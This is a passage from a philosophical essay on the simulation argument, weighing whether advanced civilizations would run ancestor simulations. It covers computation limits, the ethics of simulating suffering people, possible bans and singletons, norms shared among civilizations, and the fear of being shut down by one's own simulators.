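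This argument is strong for simulators who maximize happiness, but few humans behave as if that were their only aim. Parents have children without first asking whether the same money would support happier children elsewhere. A mourner wants a particular person back, and a historian wants to understand a particular century. Neither would accept a paradise full of strangers as a substitute. Pearce thinks our attachment to life as it is partly reflects a bias towards whatever already exists, and he may be right that mature beings would outgrow it. But the argument would then depend on a change in their values as well as on the other uses for the computation.

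### Waiting for a colder universe

A civilization might also save its computation for later. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) proposes that advanced civilizations gather resources and then become inactive for a very long time. The paper calls this *aestivation*, the term for sleeping through a hot season, and offers it as an explanation of why we see no aliens.

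Their reasoning starts from a physical limit. Erasing one bit of information takes at least

E = kT ln 2

of energy, where k is a constant of nature and T is the temperature of the surroundings that receive the waste heat. Computers can avoid many erasures by working reversibly, but they still have to erase bits to correct errors. The background radiation that fills space is now about three degrees above absolute zero. In about 1.4 trillion years, the temperature of empty space will level off near 3 × 10^-30 degrees, so the same energy could pay for about 10^30 times as many erasures.

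If each operation in a human history erased one bit, running the history today would take at least 4 × 10^14 joules at Bostrom's high estimate of the number of operations, or about five days' output from a large power station. But if Sandberg and colleagues are right, the same energy could eventually run 10^30 histories. Even a civilization that mainly wanted to simulate its ancestors would therefore have a strong reason to wait.

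Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) reject this reasoning in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*. Erasing a bit moves disorder out of the computer, and Sandberg and colleagues assume this disorder has to go into the background radiation. Bennett and colleagues point out that today's universe has many other places to put it. For example, an engine running between a hot object and a cold one can power the erasures and put the disorder into the cold object. The number of bits it can erase before the two temperatures become equal doesn't depend on how cold space is. Waiting would help only after a civilization had taken control of all the matter it could reach and used up every such temperature difference.

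The criticism is convincing because the original paper gives no reason why a civilization would have to ignore these other places. It removes the advantage of waiting, but the supply of usable order is still limited, so simulating a history uses up some that could have served another purpose.

Even if waiting were worthwhile, it would only delay the simulations, and proposition (2) concerns whether civilizations ever run them. Sandberg and colleagues suggest that a mature civilization could pause its own thinking and experience the wait as an instant, so it would wake with its old interests and far more computation. They conclude that, if this later era is possible, we may be more likely to be in a historical simulation running then than to be the original population. Postponement could therefore greatly increase N_I. It would support proposition (2) only if civilizations commonly died out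 or changed their minds while waiting.

### How small the share would have to be

Tomasik estimates what fraction of advanced civilizations' computation, measured by the amount of conscious experience in it, might go to simulating planets about to colonize space. He thinks it could be close to 100 percent or below 10^-15, and uses one part in a million in his calculations. That guess assumes that one part in 10,000 goes to ancestor simulations of all kinds, and that 1 percent of those cover the period just before space colonization. The one-in-10,000 figure could be an average over very different possibilities, such as a 0.05 percent chance that civilizations spend 20 percent of their computation on ancestor simulations and a much larger chance that they spend almost nothing.

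The share could be far smaller than any of these figures without making simulated people rare. If a tenth of civilizations mature and each mature one has 10^85 operations, simulated people are a minority only if mature civilizations run an average of fewer than ten human histories each. That would take less than about 1.5 × 10^-47 of their computation. Even a civilization that ranked ancestor simulations very low among its interests would almost certainly devote more than that to them.

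Competing uses for the computation can therefore make proposition (2) true if nearly every mature civilization is entirely controlled by agents with insatiable goals that neither include nor require creating people like us. Everyone else in these civilizations would have to lack even modest resources of their own, because one member with ordinary curiosity could run 67,000 histories with a single second on a planetary computer. Where such people exist and are free to act, competing projects lower N_I but don't bring f_I close to zero.

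An insatiable ruler might also leave these people some computation. Giving up one part in 10^30 would barely reduce its resources, and might be worthwhile if it avoided a conflict. Sandberg and colleagues mention another possible reason. A civilization unsure of its ultimate values might hedge by accommodating alternatives, especially when doing so is easy. This works if the civilization treats each alternative as entitled to a share. If it simply maximizes expected value, and each additional operation is worth as much as the last under every alternative, it will still put all its computation into the single best use.

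Insatiable goals could also produce far more simulations than ordinary curiosity would. A civilization that wanted to replay its past as many times as possible would use all its resources to run simulations and acquire more computation, and could run about 7 × 10^47 histories. If only one mature civilization in 10^40 had that goal and the rest ran no simulations, the average would still be about 70 million histories per mature civilization. Nearly all human-type observers would then be simulated, even though almost every civilization preferred to use its computers for other things. Whether competing uses for computation keep simulated people rare therefore depends on which insatiable goals occur, particularly among AI systems.

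## Moral objections to creating simulated people who suffer

A civilization might refuse to simulate its past, even with computation to spare, because the simulated people would suffer. In a faithful simulation of the Lisbon earthquake of 1 November 1755, thousands of conscious people would be crushed and burned. A faithful simulation of all human history would include every war, famine and slave ship. It would also include the deaths of tens of billions of children, since roughly half of all children in most past societies died before adulthood.

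The simulators know this before they start. Nothing forces them to run the program, and they could stop it at any moment. The people inside never agreed to take part and can't leave, and the simulators hide the truth from them to keep the results useful. In the imagined study of the Cuban missile crisis, the two sets of runs produce a total of 520 nuclear wars. If each war killed 100 million, the historians would have killed 52 billion people to learn how much difference one decision made.

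Chalmers argues in *Reality+* that it can be wrong to harm people even if they are simulated. He imagines an intelligence agency that creates people with fully simulated brains to study how humans react to torture, and says this is morally horrific if those people are conscious. He thinks that consciousness is what makes a being matter morally, and that a simulated brain would have the same kind of consciousness as the original. He also considers the case where we are the simulated people. He thinks it would be wrong for our simulators to kill five of us to save one of themselves, and concludes that it would also be wrong for us to kill five people we simulate to save one of us.

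### The comparison with parents

Bostrom says advanced civilizations might prohibit ancestor simulations because the simulated people would suffer, but he doubts that this reason is decisive. He argues that, from our present point of view, it isn't clear that creating a human race is immoral, and that we tend to see great ethical value in humanity's existence. Few people who know human history wish that humanity had never existed.

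But people can be glad that something exists without approving of what produced it. A woman whose parents met in a prison camp may be glad to be alive, but that does not excuse the people who built the camp. The millionth run of human history may also lack some of the value of the first. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) tentatively proposes that running the same program twice produces twice as much conscious experience. A repeat would then contain as much joy and misery as the original. If part of humanity's value lies in its existing at all, or in what it may become, the repeat would add less value than the original did, with the same amount of misery.

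Parents also create people who will suffer. McMahan (2024), in *Thou Shalt Not Create; But If Thou Dost, Thou Shalt Kill?*, writes that most people, or at least most secular people in the West, accept that creating people is generally permissible. But parents don't know what will happen to their child, and they usually try to protect it. Simulators who replay the Lisbon earthquake know which streets will burn and could put out the fires. Few people would defend parents who knew that their child would burn to death at six and did nothing, though they could have put out the fire. Schwitzgebel argues that creators owe their creatures benevolence because they are responsible for the creatures' existence and for how happy or miserable the creatures are.

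Like simulators, parents can't ask the people they create for consent. Singh (2019), in *The Hypothetical Consent Objection to Anti-Natalism*, draws on the philosopher Seana Shiffrin to reject the common reply that children would have agreed to life's harms in order to have its benefits. In Shiffrin's best-known example, a rich man drops gold bars from a plane as gifts to islanders, and one bar breaks an islander's arm. The islander may be better off overall, but the rich man still wronged him. A surgeon may cut into an unconscious patient to prevent something worse, whereas the gold only provided a benefit. Creating a person is more like dropping the gold, because nobody needs to be rescued from not existing.

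This argument implies that having children is also wrong, which most people won't accept. Someone who wants to permit parenthood but forbid ancestor simulations could say that parents can reasonably expect their child to know the basic facts of its situation and still be glad to exist. Simulated people might be just as glad, but they would not know that someone had planned their misfortunes and was watching them.

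It is less clear how much the deception itself matters. Chalmers argues that a large, stable simulation would contain most of what gives life value, including real feelings, relationships and achievements. On his view, the woman buying coffee in Lisbon has real friends and is mistaken mainly about what her world is made of and who made it.

### Whether a life worth living can wrong the person who lives it

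Suppose simulators can run either a harsh history that follows the records or a gentle one with good medicine and few wars from the beginning, and they choose the harsh one. A weaver in it has forty difficult years that are still, on the whole, worth living. She would never have existed in the gentle history, which would have had different people in it, like the altered histories of Lisbon. The simulators' choice was therefore not worse for her, and the same is true of nearly everyone else in the harsh history whose life is worth living.

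Philosophers call this the *non-identity problem*. It arises from the idea, in Derek Parfit's words, that "what is bad must be bad for someone". In his example, a community uses up its natural resources, and life becomes much worse after two centuries. The people alive by then would not have been born if the community had conserved its resources, yet using up the resources still seems wrong.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* describes several responses. A few philosophers accept that such choices aren't wrong. Others reject Parfit's formula and compare how well off people are in each outcome, whoever they are. On this view, simulators who could run the gentle history should not run the harsh one. But the simplest version of the view would favour running harsh histories that contained more good than bad if there were no better use for the computation. Still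 others hold that an act can wrong people without making them worse off, as Shiffrin's argument suggests, or that it can be wrong because of the agent's motives. If motives decide the matter, simulating the past may be wrong for someone seeking amusement but not for a daughter trying to recover her mother.

Even if the non-identity defence works, it applies only to lives worth living. A baby who lives for three days in constant pain gains nothing from existing. If one life in a thousand is this bad, one simulated human history would contain 100 million such lives.

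The defence also covers only the choice of which history to start. Once the weaver exists and has an infected tooth, the simulators can stop the pain and she will still be the same person. If they leave her in pain, they do make her worse off than she could have been.

### Benatar's asymmetry

The philosopher David Benatar argues in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006) that coming into existence is always a harm if the life contains any pain. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, his argument relies on an asymmetry between pain and pleasure:

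| | The person exists | The person never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | Present, which is bad | Absent, which is good even though nobody enjoys its absence |
| Pleasure | Present, which is good | Absent, which is not bad because nobody misses it |

Benatar argues that never existing is better than existing, because someone who never exists avoids pain and is not deprived of pleasure. According to *Introduction: Better never to kill?*, he extends this concern to all sentient beings, which would include simulated people. His argument would forbid simulating even a joyful history if its people occasionally felt minor pain.

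Benatar's view would not forbid simulating a history without pain. The philosopher Campbell Brown quotes Benatar's statement that a life containing only good "is neither a harm nor a benefit". Brown sees a problem with this, because two painless lives would both be exactly as good as never existing, even if one had more pleasure, yet Benatar's view also seems to imply that the more pleasant life is better.

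Benatar's asymmetry between pain and pleasure is also doubtful. If the absence of pain can be good even when nobody exists to enjoy it, it is hard to see why the absence of pleasure can't be bad when nobody exists to miss it. Benatar replies that the asymmetry explains the common belief that it is wrong to create a miserable child but not wrong to decline to create a happy one. Many people who hold that belief also think parenthood is permissible, so they need another explanation for it. For them, the case against ancestor simulations has to rest on something simulators do that parents don't.

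### Permitting harm and designing it

Simulators might say that they only permit suffering, because they set the initial conditions and the simulated people start the wars. Many moral traditions treat allowing harm as less serious than causing it.

This defence is more plausible when simulators let events take their own course. They are then a little like the founders of a city, who know that some of its citizens will commit murder. But in a faithful reconstruction, if the fire misses a street that burned in 1755, the simulators have to send it there. The researchers who make Kennedy order air strikes likewise cause the extra wars themselves.

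Schwitzgebel points out that it is worse for a child to die through murder or neglect than through an unforeseeable accident. Simulators who only watch are at best neglectful, because they started the program and could easily stop the harm.

It also matters whether the simulators need the suffering for their research. A historian of the coffee trade would be willing to leave out enslaved plantation workers' pain if doing so didn't change the simulated prices, but a historian studying how people endured slavery may be unable to leave it out.

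### Less cruel simulations

Saad suggests that experiments could use simulated subjects who are unconscious or have only pleasant experiences. Historical simulators could likewise leave out the worst pain, as the AI Turchin describes would when reviving the dead. Bostrom mentions a more far-fetched possibility, that all memories of suffering are false, and adds that nobody can take this seriously while suffering. False memories would also cause new pain, since a mother who falsely remembers her child's death still grieves.

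Bostrom and Shulman propose that nobody should create suffering digital minds for entertainment. They would allow happy digital actors to play characters in pain, as human actors do. But an actor that built a detailed model of its character might contain a second mind that really suffered. Programs that imitate suffering without being conscious could also be acceptable, if they are possible.

Even if simulators left the people who would suffer unconscious, conscious simulated people might still be common. If there would otherwise be 1,000 of them for each unsimulated person, and simulators left the half with the worst lives unconscious, there would still be 500.

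Simulators could also compensate people afterwards. Bostrom and Shulman suggest saving copies of early AI systems so that society can later make up for the restrictions it placed on them. Simulators could give everyone an afterlife, as Turchin's AI would. Simulating a thousand happy years for each of 100 billion people would take about as much computation as 20 complete human histories, which Bostrom's planetary computer could perform in less than a thousandth of a second. Almost every life could then be good overall, including the life of the baby who died after three days. But the simulated people would still not have consented to suffer, and a kidnapper wrongs his victim even if he later pays him well.

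Simulators could get consent by using the immersions Franceschi describes, with volunteers from their own civilization living all the historical lives. If minds can be copied, one volunteer could fill any number of roles. Bostrom and Shulman warn against a similar arrangement, in which an unusually compliant mind copies itself to form an enormous exploited underclass. They also think we should avoid creating minds that are likely to be miserable, even if those minds would approve of being created, because their makers could have engineered that approval.

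The objection is therefore much stronger against simulations that reproduce history faithfully, without relief or compensation, than against ancestor simulations in general. A civilization could take the objection seriously and still run a great many simulations that use volunteers, limit pain and provide an afterlife. The objection would make proposition (2) true only if it persuaded civilizations to give up these simulations too.

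### Whether starting a simulation creates anyone

In *Algorithmic idealism* (2025), the physicist Markus Müller proposes a theory that would remove the basis of the objection. In this theory, a person is fundamentally a *self state*, a pattern of information that includes everything they remember and perceive at a given moment. All possible self states exist as mathematical structures, and a law determines how likely each is to follow another. Starting a simulation, like giving birth, therefore doesn't create a conscious being who would otherwise not exist. It creates physical conditions that represent the person and let others "share the world" with them.

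If this is right, the weaver's toothache is part of mathematical reality whether or not anyone simulates her, so refusing to run the program would not spare her the pain. Shutting down a simulation that receives no information from outside would not kill its inhabitants either, since their experiences would continue.

The theory would also make it harder to help simulated people. Müller describes someone who puts a giant pink rabbit beside the house of a simulated woman called Charlie. The figure on the screen is astonished, but Charlie herself will probably go on experiencing a world with no rabbit, and a different conscious being has taken her place in the simulation. An attempt to cure a simulated weaver's toothache might fail in the same way, because the simulators would see a healthy weaver while the original was still in pain.

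Müller himself says algorithmic idealism is unlikely to be true, and its mathematics is incomplete. A simulator who gave it a 10 percent chance of being true should lower their estimate of the expected harm by only 10 percent. Under the theory, "I am probably simulated" also doesn't follow from "most people are simulated", so anyone who uses it to excuse ancestor simulations has to give up much of Bostrom's argument.

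### Mind crime and other catastrophes

Even someone who accepts the objection could create people who suffer by accident, if their models of people turned out to be conscious. Bostrom uses the term *mind crime* for harm that an AI does to conscious beings within its own computations. For example, an AI predicting how people would respond to a famine might simulate conscious people starving. Because such harm would change nothing outside the computer, Bostrom and Shulman think that regulators may have to monitor what happens inside an AI's computations.

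Saad explains how this could happen even in an AI that otherwise behaves well. Its makers might give it the values of a decent person who does not care about suffering inside computer programs. It might also wrongly conclude that its subprograms are unconscious, or mistake their pain for pleasure. He compares this to an accident at OpenAI in which, while the developers slept, a language model learned to produce the most negative text it could because a sign in the code was reversed. If large simulations with conscious minds become feasible, he thinks there is about a 40 percent chance that humans will run them on a large scale without believing that anyone inside is conscious.

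Mind crime is part of Saad's catalogue of simulations that would themselves be catastrophes. The catalogue also includes:

- **Research** that simulates wars, disasters or evolution many times over to measure how often something happens.
- **Entertainment** such as the strategy game *StarCraft II*, where dozens of characters typically die in a round, if future characters were conscious.
- **Work** by simulated employees whose owners keep them anxious because anxious employees produce more.
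- **Threats** to put uncooperative digital minds into unpleasant simulations.
- **Cruelty** by people who want victims. At present they can't easily create people to hurt, and they have to hide what they do. Simulation would make both easier.

Only some of these simulations would involve people like us. A simulated employee might have little in common with a human being, while research on past wars would need human-type observers. The catalogue strengthens the moral case for restricting simulations, but moral disapproval might not be enough, because some of these simulators would not know they were hurting anyone and others would not care. It is a separate question whether nearly every civilization would accept the objection and enforce it.

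### What our own suffering suggests

If we are simulated, our own world is evidence about the people who made it. Schwitzgebel notes that much of its suffering seems unnecessary, from tooth decay to the Holocaust. He concludes that our simulators either can't prevent it or prefer not to. He finds the first unlikely, since anyone able to build such a world could probably have given Hitler a heart attack without arousing suspicion. The second would make them cruel or grossly irresponsible, and he asks what kind of ethics review board would approve the experiment. *Theodicy and the simulation hypothesis*, a forum post, adds that good simulators would have given us more bliss.

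Theologians have long defended God against the same charge of creating people who suffer. Leibniz held that this is the best of all possible worlds, so preventing any one evil would have led to something worse. The philosopher Eleonore Stump suggests that people suffer only what gives them their best chance to flourish. Schwitzgebel replies that someone already certain of God's goodness might accept such a view, but that nobody would reach it by examining a world in which children starve.

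We can infer more from his reasoning about what kind of simulators we might have than about whether we have any. Suppose there are 1,000 simulated humanlike histories for each unsimulated one, and humane simulators run 900 of them. Suppose also that only one in 1,000 humane simulations contains as much suffering as our history, while all callous simulations and unsimulated histories do. For each unsimulated history, there are then about 0.9 humane simulations and 100 callous ones with this much suffering. Someone who observes this much suffering should reduce their probability of being in a humane simulation from about 90 percent to about 1 percent. But their odds of being simulated at all fall only from 1,000:1 to about 101:1. If all 1,000 simulations were humane, those odds would fall to 1:1.

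Only someone who already believes that nearly all simulators would be humane can treat the suffering we see as strong evidence that we are not simulated. The suffering gives no independent reason to believe that simulators would be humane. If we are not simulated, it comes from nature and from one another, so we can't infer anything from it about the morals of mature civilizations.

Humane simulators could also have made a world that looks like ours. They might be trying to prevent a much greater disaster, planning to compensate everyone after death, or simulating the worst-off people without consciousness, so that those people only appear to suffer. Each of us feels only our own pain and infers everyone else's from what they say and do. Someone with a fairly comfortable life therefore has weaker evidence against humane simulators than someone in agony does.

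## Whether shared values, lost interest or law could stop nearly everyone

Bostrom suggests three things that could stop nearly all mature civilizations from running ancestor simulations. They might all conclude that running them is wrong, their members might all lose interest, or their laws might restrain the members who still want to run them. His later work suggests a fourth possibility, that advanced civilizations share norms with one another.

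### Whether intelligent minds would agree that it is wrong

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If they are right, and running ancestor simulations is wrong, any civilization could discover this, just as any could discover that there is no largest prime number. Mature civilizations would have better minds than ours and perhaps millions of years to think, so a realist might expect nearly all of them to reach the same answer. A contributor to *LLM alignment, ethical and mathematical realism* expects independent minds to agree broadly on the value of consciousness, compassion and the relief of suffering, but not on the cosmic value of offering incense.

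Such moral agreement could also lead to more simulations. If we should bring back the dead whenever we can, civilizations that discovered this would have a duty to simulate their past. And even if simulation is wrong, knowing this would prevent it only if civilizations acted on that knowledge.

The *orthogonality thesis* casts doubt on that last step. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) states it this way: more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. An AI that wants only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay could be as intelligent as one that wants to relieve suffering. He also uses Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pain except pain on Tuesdays. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache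 on Wednesday. Parfit considered this irrational, but the man could still be an excellent planner.

A moral realist can object that moral facts motivate anyone who fully understands them. Bostrom answers that an agent might lack whatever faculty this understanding requires and still be superb at planning. His answer fails if great intelligence always brings full moral understanding. If that understanding also always motivated agents to act on it, many combinations of intelligence and goals would be impossible.

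*The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* opens with an objection from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who thinks that anyone who accepts the thesis in practice can't see education and knowledge as ways to improve morally. But education might improve people because they already care about others and learn how to act on that concern, in which case it might not improve the sand-counting AI.

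In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong defends a narrower version of the thesis, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals are physically possible. Some people expect a clever AI to work out the right morality, and an earlier version of the paper says its aim is to make them argue for that view instead of assuming it. Their argument would have to be very strong to support proposition (2), because even one willing civilization in 100,000 could be too many.

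The orthogonality thesis concerns which minds are possible, not which are common, so civilizations could still acquire similar values by developing in similar ways. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom suggests that societies with AI advisers and reliable ways to redesign themselves might be drawn towards the same values. He doesn't think the lack of such convergence so far is strong evidence against it, because technology will profoundly change the conditions. This is a better reason to expect agreement than intelligence alone, but the shared values might not condemn ancestor simulations.

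Agreement would also leave some dissenters. In a civilization of ten billion, if all but one in a million members accepted that simulation is wrong, 10,000 would still reject that view. Agreement might help a civilization pass a ban, but as Bostrom notes, somebody would still have to enforce it.

### What losing interest would require

A civilization would need no ban on ancestor simulations if its members lost interest in running them, but almost every individual would have to lose interest. The friends in Cannon's story who simulate their own families would have to stop wanting to, as would nearly every historian, mourner and game player. The change would also have to last, so a civilization that kept creating new minds would have to create almost none with that interest.

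Bostrom thinks human motives would have to change significantly for nearly everyone to lose interest in running ancestor simulations, though he allows that mature beings may regard many of our desires as silly. According to *The Superintelligent Will*, agents have reason to protect their goals from change, so some desires might survive. For example, a historian who could redesign her own mind would probably keep her love of the past, since without it she would abandon her work. Bostrom adds that a digital mind copied from a human brain might keep some human motives even after becoming superintelligent, although copying or enhancement could corrupt them.

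He also describes how agents can lose their goals. Humans often let their values drift, perhaps because we don't know exactly what they are. An agent might also deliberately delete part of its goals if storing that part takes more resources than it is likely to be worth. This is a poor explanation for lost interest in ancestor simulations, because that interest matters more once an agent can run them.

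Members of a mature civilization could also lose interest in their ancestors but still simulate similar people to predict what rivals will do. Lost interest would therefore stop these simulations only if it extended to practical uses, or if something else made those uses unnecessary.

Bostrom concludes that if proposition (2) is true, no mature society has members who are wealthy and independent, have ordinary human desires, and are free to pursue them. Members who lost interest in running simulations would no longer have all of those desires, and a ban would limit their freedom to act on them. A society could also keep its members from having enough computing power to simulate anyone.

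Such a society need not be oppressive in general. Its members could be rich, humanlike and free to do almost anything except run ancestor simulations, just as people in free countries today may not own nerve gas. But anyone who pictures the far future as present-day humanity with better technology must also assume an effective ban to believe proposition (2), because without one somebody would run the simulations.

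### What enforcing a ban would take

Someone could break such a ban using very small computers. Bostrom cites a design by the engineer Eric Drexler for a computer the size of a sugar cube, excluding cooling and power supply, that would perform 10^21 instructions per second. If one instruction counts as one operation, a single cube could simulate between 10,000 and ten million human brains in real time, depending on how much computation a brain requires. At the highest estimate, simulating all of human history in a year would take about 500 million cubes, which would form a block about eight metres on each side. Running the same simulation over a thousand years would take about half a cubic metre of cubes.

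The authorities would have to watch for machines like this on every settled planet and in the space between them, for as long as the civilization lasted. Waste heat would help them find computers, but permitted computers produce it too. They would also have to inspect the programs and decide which ones contained people, and nobody has devised a reliable test for that.

Suppose a civilization lasts a million years and somebody tries to break a ban on ancestor simulations once a year. Each successful attempt gets one second on a planetary computer, enough to simulate 67,000 complete histories. If a tenth of civilizations mature and all of those match this one, simulated people are a minority only if fewer than about one attempt in seven billion succeeds. A ban that reliable would probably discourage most people from trying, which would make it easier to enforce. But punishing someone after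 a successful attempt would not change how many people had already been simulated.

Changing citizens' motives might work better than inspecting their computers. Bostrom points out that agents able to redesign themselves could make honouring their commitments a final goal and let others verify the change, which they could use to enforce agreements among themselves. A society could legally require every member to commit to the ban in this way before getting access to a powerful computer. The scheme would fail if anyone found a way to fake the verification.

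Bostrom suggests that even current or near-future AI could help a government impose one view on everyone, through automatic censorship and lie detectors that discourage forbidden thoughts. He thinks permanent, worldwide control of this kind may be becoming feasible for the first time. He presents this as a danger, but a ban on ancestor simulations would need similarly durable control.

### Giving one power control

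Bostrom calls a world order a *singleton* if it has a single decision-making power at the highest level that can prevent any challenge to its rule. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or an AI. If several independent powers share a civilization, a person forbidden to run simulations under one of them can move to another, and each power can inspect only its own territory. A singleton could inspect the whole civilization, and there would be no other power to move to.

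The singleton would still have to deal with distance. If someone breaks the ban on a planet 1,000 light-years from the capital, the news takes 1,000 years to arrive and the response takes at least as long. It would therefore need local enforcers it could trust to act without instructions. Copies of one AI might do this well, since each copy would have the same goal and a reason to protect that goal from change.

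A singleton could enforce a ban on ancestor simulations, but whether it would depends on its values alone. It might have no objection to them, or it might forbid private simulations and run its own, much as some governments keep nuclear weapons but forbid citizens to own them. The orthogonality thesis applies to rulers as well as to ordinary members of a civilization, so a ruler's intelligence doesn't guarantee that it will abstain. Believers in proposition (2) still have to explain why nearly every ruler would abstain.

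### Two attempts at prohibition

In 2021 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger called for a worldwide moratorium, lasting until 2050, on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. He worried that such research could lead to an enormous amount of artificial suffering. The moratorium would rule out ancestor simulations long before anyone could build one, but it remains a proposal.

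The moratorium's terms also show how hard it is to write such a rule. A developer who believes that a program can't be conscious doesn't knowingly risk creating a conscious one, so people could create conscious programs by mistake without breaking the rule. And the moratorium would end in 2050 unless governments extended it, whereas proposition (2) requires restraint for as long as civilizations last.

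But temporary rules can become permanent. Bostrom imagines world leaders agreeing to a six-month halt on running advanced AI models. During those months public opinion might harden, and the agencies enforcing the halt might gain power and a reason to keep it going. A moratorium on artificial consciousness could last in the same way, especially if it began before many people had an interest in ending it.

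Many countries had prohibited heritable genome editing by 2018, and scientists widely agreed that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. That November, the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited in an attempt to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born later. A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison.

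By ordinary standards the rule worked fairly well. Many laboratories had the necessary tools, and almost all obeyed it. But the world learned of the breach only after the twins were born, and imprisoning those responsible could not undo it. Breaking a ban on ancestor simulations could create more people than have ever lived on Earth. It would also be easier to hide, because edited children grow up among other people, while a finished simulation may leave no trace outside the computer. The case is weaker evidence about a singleton, which could monitor people far more closely than any government could in 2018.

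A civilization might also ban ancestor simulations for reasons unrelated to the suffering of simulated people. *Digital Necrolatry* (Floudas 2024) proposes prohibiting "thanabots", AI systems that imitate the dead, on ethical, sociological and legal grounds. It examines their social and psychological effects, which matter even if the thanabots are not conscious. But a law written to protect the dead and their families might cover only reconstructions of real people, leaving simulators free to create people who never lived.

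### Norms among civilizations

In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom argues that there is probably a "cosmic host", his term for whatever beings' preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. They might be galactic civilizations, superintelligences, simulators or gods. He suggests that they may have norms, as human societies do. Such norms could develop through contact or similar histories, or because civilizations that never meet predict one another's choices and act accordingly.

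A civilization with no moral objection might still follow these norms, either because others could affect things it cares about or because it trusts their moral judgement. Shared norms could therefore cause many civilizations to abstain. But Bostrom doesn't say that these norms would cover ancestor simulations, and he allows that the host's members might be in conflict or have nothing to do with one another.

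Enforcement would be especially hard between civilizations. Neighbours might notice an invasion fleet or a new settlement near the border, but they couldn't easily see which programs were running on a computer deep inside another's territory. Civilizations that negotiated would have little reason to trust promises they couldn't check, and those that never met would have to predict what the others would do.

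The 2026 LessWrong essay *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* tries to work out which norms very different civilizations would recognize. It starts with two people who have agreed to meet in Paris during the day but haven't set a time or place and can't communicate. Both will probably go to the Eiffel Tower at noon, because each expects the other to think of it. The economist Thomas Schelling studied such points of agreement. The essay's question is whether beings from every kind of successful civilization would agree on calling something "good" or "bad" if they were all trying to give the same answer.

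The essay concludes that they would choose "bad" for stealing, because any organized group needs stable expectations about who controls what, and almost any intelligent being could see this. The case for "stealing is good" is much more contrived. The resulting norm is simple and applies when all else is equal, so stealing counts against a plan but doesn't always rule it out.

"Causing suffering is bad" might pass the same test, but "never run an ancestor simulation" is a much less obvious point of agreement, because such a simulation contains both misery and lives that people are glad to have. A critic commenting on *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* points out that the answer may depend on how one divides the question, since some groups condemn stealing from members and approve of stealing from outsiders. Civilizations might similarly condemn simulations full of misery and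 approve of gentler ones.

The essay's author also says that beings can recognize a norm without following it. In some communities where the author grew up, everyone knew that the expected answer about premarital sex was "bad", and most people had it anyway. Another commenter imagines a civilization of countless agents that all serve one central superintelligence and might take resources from one another all the time without considering it a moral issue. This matters for proposition (2) because a singleton could enforce a ban most easily but might have little use for norms that develop among independent parties.

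If norms among civilizations cover simulations, they seem more likely to regulate simulations than to ban them all. Bostrom compares a civilization in good standing to a good citizen, who is free to pursue some private interests within the rules. He suggests that cosmic norms might let each civilization use some of its resources for its own purposes, however peculiar. Those purposes could include running ancestor simulations, perhaps with limits on suffering.

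A compromise between different moral views would probably have a similar result. A contributor to *Acausal normalcy* had the impression, after reading about many moral philosophies, that none opposes reducing suffering except in special cases such as retribution. The contributor also argues that cooperation across distant worlds implies a single best compromise morality, and that anyone who departs from it gives up gains from trade. If some parties want to see their dead again and others want to prevent suffering, a rule that allows only painless simulations gives the two groups together more of what they want than a complete ban, which serves only the second group.

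The AI researcher known as davidad goes further in *LLM alignment, ethical and mathematical realism*. He proposes that minds throughout the multiverse share a policy for choosing which simulations to run, and that ethical ways of living are those the policy favours. Under this theory, civilizations following the policy would run some simulations but not others.

One of Bostrom's reasons for believing in a cosmic host also counts against a complete ban. He says the simulation argument makes it fairly likely that we are simulated, in which case at least one simulator exists. Anyone who believes in the host for this reason accepts that some of its members run simulations of people like us. His other reasons, such as the possibility of an infinite universe full of civilizations, are compatible with a ban.

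Regulation would keep simulated people rare only if it were extremely strict. By the earlier estimate, an expanding civilization could eventually perform 10^85 operations. If cosmic norms allowed it to use only one part in 10^30 of these for ancestor simulations, it could still run about 7 × 10^17 complete human histories.

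## Fear of being shut down as a reason not to simulate

Members of a civilization with no moral or legal objection to ancestor simulations might still not run them because they were afraid of dying. If they are simulated themselves, their world depends on somebody else's computer, and any simulations they ran would add to its load. The computer's owners might respond by switching it off. Thomas quotes Jenkins, who concluded in 2006 that simulations will probably end around the point in history when the technology to create them becomes widely available, and that planning beyond that date is therefore futile.

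Greene developed this worry into an argument against ever running ancestor simulations. It has four steps:

1. A civilization that is about to run ancestor simulations has learned that civilizations can survive long enough to do so and may want to. It should conclude that it is probably simulated itself.
2. A computer in base reality, the level that nobody simulates, ultimately has to carry out every operation of every simulated computer. Simulations inside simulations could increase its work without limit.
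3. The simplest way to deal with a program that uses too much computing power is to stop it, as programmers do today.
4. Starting a simulation may therefore destroy the civilization that starts it. It would be irrational to take this risk unless destruction were exceedingly improbable.

Greene bases the last step on how scientists already behave. Before the Large Hadron Collider opened, physicists checked whether its collisions could destroy the Earth and concluded that they posed no threat. If they had found even a 0.001 percent chance of disaster, he says, only extreme rewards could have justified going ahead.

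A civilization can't remove the danger of being shut down by building safeguards into its own simulations. If it programs its simulations to stop before their inhabitants simulate anyone, it has evidence that its own simulators did the same. If it allows ten layers of nested simulations, it has to consider that it may be in the tenth. Simulators could alter a simulation instead of ending it, perhaps by making its computers fail, but Greene thinks this would often spoil the research they ran it for.

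The first step is the most doubtful. As Thomas argued, most simulated worlds probably don't run many simulations themselves, so running them may be evidence against being simulated. The physicist Sean Carroll gives a reason to expect that most don't in *Maybe We Do Not Live in a Simulation* (2016). Each layer has less computing power than the one that runs it, so there must be a bottom layer whose inhabitants can't simulate anyone. If simulations multiply from layer to layer, most simulated people live in that bottom layer.

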